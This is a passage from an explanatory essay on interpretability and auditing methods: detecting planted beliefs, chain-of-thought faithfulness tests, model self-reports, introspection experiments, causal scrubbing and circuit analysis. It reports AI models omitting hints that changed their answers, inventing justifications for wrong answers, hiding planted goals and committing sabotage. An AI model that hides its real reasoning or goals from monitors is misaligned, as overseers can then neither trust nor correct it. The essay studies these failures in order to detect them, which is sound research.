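Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cake, a model can predict those texts better by representing cake all the time. Removing the difference from the activations made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, which fits the explanation. The result on ordinary text was unclear for the third model.

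Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace. Mixing the fine-tuning text with an equal amount of unrelated text weakened the traces so much that investigators could no longer reliably name even the general subject, though in one small Llama model it also weakened the planted belief. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from broad training on many tasks, so a method that finds planted beliefs might well have missed it.

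*AuditBench* found a similar pattern, in that its document-trained models were the easiest to investigate. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* later introduced a method that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and keeps only the dominant pattern in the difference. It substantially beat earlier methods on the document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on those trained with conversations. Success rates on planted causes are therefore probably too high as estimates for natural ones. However, natural causes may be easier to find in one respect, because few natural habits come with training to hide them.

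### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Researchers can also check a model's written reasoning by planting a cause in the prompt. In a test published in April 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including one that said the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

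The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead.

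Other tests gave very different rates. *Unspoken Hints* (2025), which used mathematics problems, found that models acknowledged a correct hint more than 80% of the time when it was an equation, but often less than 10% of the time when it was simply the answer. A model has to work through an equation in its written reasoning, whereas it can use a bare answer without mentioning it. Anthropic similarly noted that the questions in its own test were too easy to require a chain of thought.

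*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted the cause of a model's behavior by inserting sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into its chain of thought. The models' answers changed accordingly, but their explanations rarely disclosed the inserted reasoning. When that reasoning was plausible, the disclosure rate was 35.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 14.2% for a small Qwen3 model. When it was extreme, the rates fell to 5.1% and 1.0%. So written reasoning can strongly influence an answer even when a model's later explanation leaves it out.

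*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint that gives a professor's opinion might lead a model to take one consideration more seriously, and the model could then report that consideration correctly without mentioning the professor. The reasoning would be accurate but incomplete, and it would mislead anyone looking for the original cause. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that draws a similar distinction, in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

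The rates also depend on which model scores the transcripts. When other researchers reran Anthropic's test on thirty models in 2026, they couldn't reproduce the figures for R1. It followed wrong hints much less often than Anthropic had reported, and it seemed to mention them much more often. The choice of scoring model may explain part of the difference in mentions, since Claude 3 Opus classified significantly fewer explanations as faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts.

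All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. This could have been an artifact, because the researchers used correct hints only on questions that a model had previously got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. To check, they removed every question that a model answered correctly at least once in five tries without a hint. The typical gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 19 but remained in every model. Many newer models show only a summary of their reasoning, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of older models.

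A model's failure to mention a cause is only weak evidence that the cause didn't matter. Suppose a model, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leaves out a hint 75% of the time when the hint mattered. It would almost always leave out a hint that didn't matter. An investigator who started with even odds and then saw the model leave out the hint should favor "it didn't matter" by only about 4 to 3.

### What models report about themselves

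Researchers can ask a model how it reached an answer, rather than read its chain of thought, and compare its account with the computation. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model used two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other found the last digit using what amounts to a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

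When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is how people learn to add at school. The researchers traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the question hadn't changed the way Claude added. They propose that a model learns to describe arithmetic from text in which people describe it, but has to learn to do arithmetic in its own way. Claude's account of why it avoided a topic or praised an essay could similarly come from the explanations people usually give.

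Anthropic found a related problem in the steps Claude writes out when solving math problems. The features matched Claude's written steps for the square root of 0.64. But when Claude claimed to have done a calculation to find the cosine of a large number, Anthropic found no evidence of that calculation in the features. This second finding is less certain because the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and the calculation could have happened in the rest.

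Some reports may still depend on what happens inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. It must also have registered the state in some way before reporting it. For example, a model pushed to write "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with that word without having registered anything beforehand.

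To test this, Lindsey again planted a cause. He recorded how text in capital letters changed a model's activations, added that pattern during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed it to them. Because the model was asked whether it noticed a thought at all, a tendency to write about shouting wouldn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey calls this only indirect evidence for the last of his conditions and stresses that the models usually fail.

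An independent researcher repeated the experiment in 2026 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, and got no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Llama wrote normally and didn't mention the concept when the injection was weak, but as the injection got strong enough for Llama to name the concept, it wrote nonsense, such as long strings of the word "caps". A finer search of the strengths in between found none that worked.

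The 400 trials covered two concepts at five strengths, with 20 trials for each combination in each of two prompt formats. If Llama had matched Claude's 20% success rate in just one of these sets of 20, the chance of seeing no successes in that set would have been $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. The lack of any successes is good evidence that size and post-training alone don't produce the ability, but it is little evidence about Claude. The researcher had also compressed Llama to save memory, and Lindsey had tested many more concepts.

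The strict scoring may have hidden a weaker ability. Other researchers found that large open models could sometimes detect that something was unusual without knowing what it was, and then guessed common concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and the strongest results when a model was playing its trained assistant character. Post-training therefore seems to affect whether a model reports an injection. These results don't support relying on a model's account of an ordinary habit, where nobody has injected anything and there is no known answer to check the account against.

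### Scrubbing an explanation

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can look for an explanation in its activations, but they need to test that explanation too. One influential method is causal scrubbing, from 2022. Suppose someone claims that one part of a network checks only whether a string contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Then giving that part a different string shouldn't change the network's behavior, as long as the numbers are equal in both strings or unequal in both.

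The tester runs the network on one string but gives that part the activations from another, chosen at random from those with the same answer. Parts that the explanation calls irrelevant get activations from any string at all. After thousands of such runs, the tester measures how much worse the network has become. A good explanation permits only swaps that do little harm. With $L$ for the network's average error, the score is

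$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the error after randomly matching the network's outputs with the wrong strings. A perfect explanation scores 100%.

The method's developers tried it on a tiny transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". Their first explanation was that two components compare the number of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. This explanation scored 88%. When they added that the first two components also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket, the score rose to 93%. They noted that they couldn't have known from the 88% score alone that something was missing. An explanation that uses a feature closely tracking the right one can score almost as well.

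A high score can also overstate how good an explanation is. The intact network was very confident, so mismatching its outputs produced a large error of 4.30. Because only 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have an error of about 0.57, which the formula turns into a score of 87%. The developers acknowledged that their most detailed explanation, which scored 72%, had a larger error than such a program, and that they should have included the comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful, because the swaps keep the network confident and confident mistakes add a lot to the error.

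### Two circuits, one network

Researchers often express an internal explanation as a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this approach as modeling behavior with a graph that shows how components causally affect one another. More than one circuit can reproduce the same behavior perfectly.

Suppose a network has to output yes when exactly one of two switches, $a$ and $b$, is on. It has four units. P is on if at least one switch is on, Q if both are, R if only $a$ is, and S if only $b$ is. The network computes P − 2Q + R + S and outputs yes if the result is above 0.5.

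| a | b | P | Q | R | S | Whole network | P and Q only | R and S only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Deleting R and S leaves a circuit that always answers correctly and computes "at least one, but not both". Deleting P and Q instead leaves a circuit that is also always correct but computes "only $a$, or only $b$". The two circuits share no inner units, and the whole network uses both.

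The labels can be ambiguous too. A unit that adds the switches takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It represents "at least one switch is on" if any value above 0 counts as on, but "both switches are on" if only 2 counts.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a real network on this task, with two inner layers of three units each. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that worked perfectly, each with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations. They also tried the opposite approach, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one.

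Larger networks had more explanations, and none of the networks tested had just one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so the problem could be milder in them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toy models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

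They also consider the reply that an explanation only has to predict and control behavior, in which case having several may do no harm. For an odd habit, whether several explanations are a problem depends on what the dispute is about. For example, if every circuit that fits includes preparation for a later word, the model looks ahead whichever circuit is right. The rhyme experiment on Claude is persuasive because its main result comes from changing the model at the line break and doesn't depend on having found a unique circuit.

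### An explanation that failed elsewhere

A circuit may also explain a model's behavior only on the prompts researchers used to find it. A 2024 study examined prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" from training or copy "Google" from the prompt. The study attributed which answer the model gives largely to a few attention heads. In GPT-2, multiplying two of these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%, apparently by suppressing the copying.

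Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced this almost exactly, with the share of true answers rising from 5% to 46%. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" in the prompt reduced the share after the intervention to 31%. Turning the prompt's second sentence into a question raised the share to 50% without any intervention. Much of the original copying therefore came from repeating a sentence word for word.

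The topic of the prompt mattered even more. After the intervention, true answers outnumbered false ones only for cars, computers and the Internet. On other topics, GPT-2 still mostly copied the false word. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and these usually asked which company made a product, when names such as "Honda Aviator" contain the answer. The original study may have located factual knowledge at the subject's name partly because the answer was written there.

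The explanation also fared poorly in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head there that strongly favored copying. Switching it off, or strengthening two heads that favored the truth, raised the share of true answers from 15% to at most 22%. Either the work is spread across more heads in Llama, or the method can't identify the right ones there. The original result was sound for the prompts tested, but the original paper presented it as a finding about how language models handle facts.

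### Should internal evidence persuade anyone on its own?

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that the evidence has to rest at least partly on behavior that people can understand. According to the paper, finding features for deception in a model that has never visibly deceived anyone wouldn't convince enough people to support a costly response, such as withdrawing the model, even if the method used to find them had strong theory and experiments behind it.

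This is mainly a claim about what will persuade people, and good evidence may not persuade many of them. But the evidence itself also warrants caution. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one model in a hundred is deceptive, only about 16% of the models it flags will be deceptive. Nobody knows a real detector's error rates on natural cases, and the rates measured on planted cases are probably too favorable.

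The case for internal evidence is strongest when behavior can't decide between explanations. If a model waits for a good opportunity to cause harm, investigators have no bad behavior to match. In other cases, such as Gemini's sabotage, the behavior is visible but the motive isn't. Internal evidence can help, as it did in Anthropic's game, where researchers found features for a hidden goal that the model tended not to reveal, although they knew from the start that there was a goal to find.

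Redwood Research accepts that internal methods can help investigators find bad behavior they would otherwise miss, and can give moderate support to one interpretation of behavior they have already seen. It warns against searching too hard for an incriminating prompt, since with enough effort investigators might make any model look bad. One reader replied that interpretability researchers could treat the argument as a challenge to explain their findings more clearly.

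*AuditBench* shows how internal evidence can lead an investigator to a behavior. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Among the versions that learned this habit from documents and had the weaker training against confession, an investigator using only chat found it in one of 16 runs. With a tool that showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, the investigator asked about AI policy and found the habit in eight. With helper-written prompts and no access to the activations, it found the habit in 15. So for now it seems reasonable to use internal evidence to decide what to test next, and to require matching behavior before acting on that evidence. That could change if a method proved reliable on habits that nobody had planted.

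| Method | What it can show | Known way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a cause and hiding it | Whether investigators can find something that others know is there | Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that natural causes may not leave |
| Reading the chain of thought | Which considerations a model wrote down | Models often omit a hint that changed their answer |
| Asking the model to explain itself | What account the model gives | The account may copy how people explain things, as with Claude's addition |
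| Injecting a concept and asking about it | Whether a report depends on the model's internal state | It works only sometimes in Claude, and failed in Llama 3.1 405B |
| Reading activations | What information is present | The model may not use that information, as with rhymes in some open models |
| Changing activations | Whether a pattern can control a behavior | Several causes may act through one control, as with refusal |
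| Causal scrubbing | Whether a stated explanation preserves performance | A nearly right feature can score well, and the baseline can flatter the result |
| Finding a circuit | A part of the network that is enough to produce the behavior | Other circuits may fit equally well, or the circuit may fail on other prompts |
| Changing the prompt or environment | Which circumstances the behavior depends on | One change can alter several things, and the model may suspect a test |
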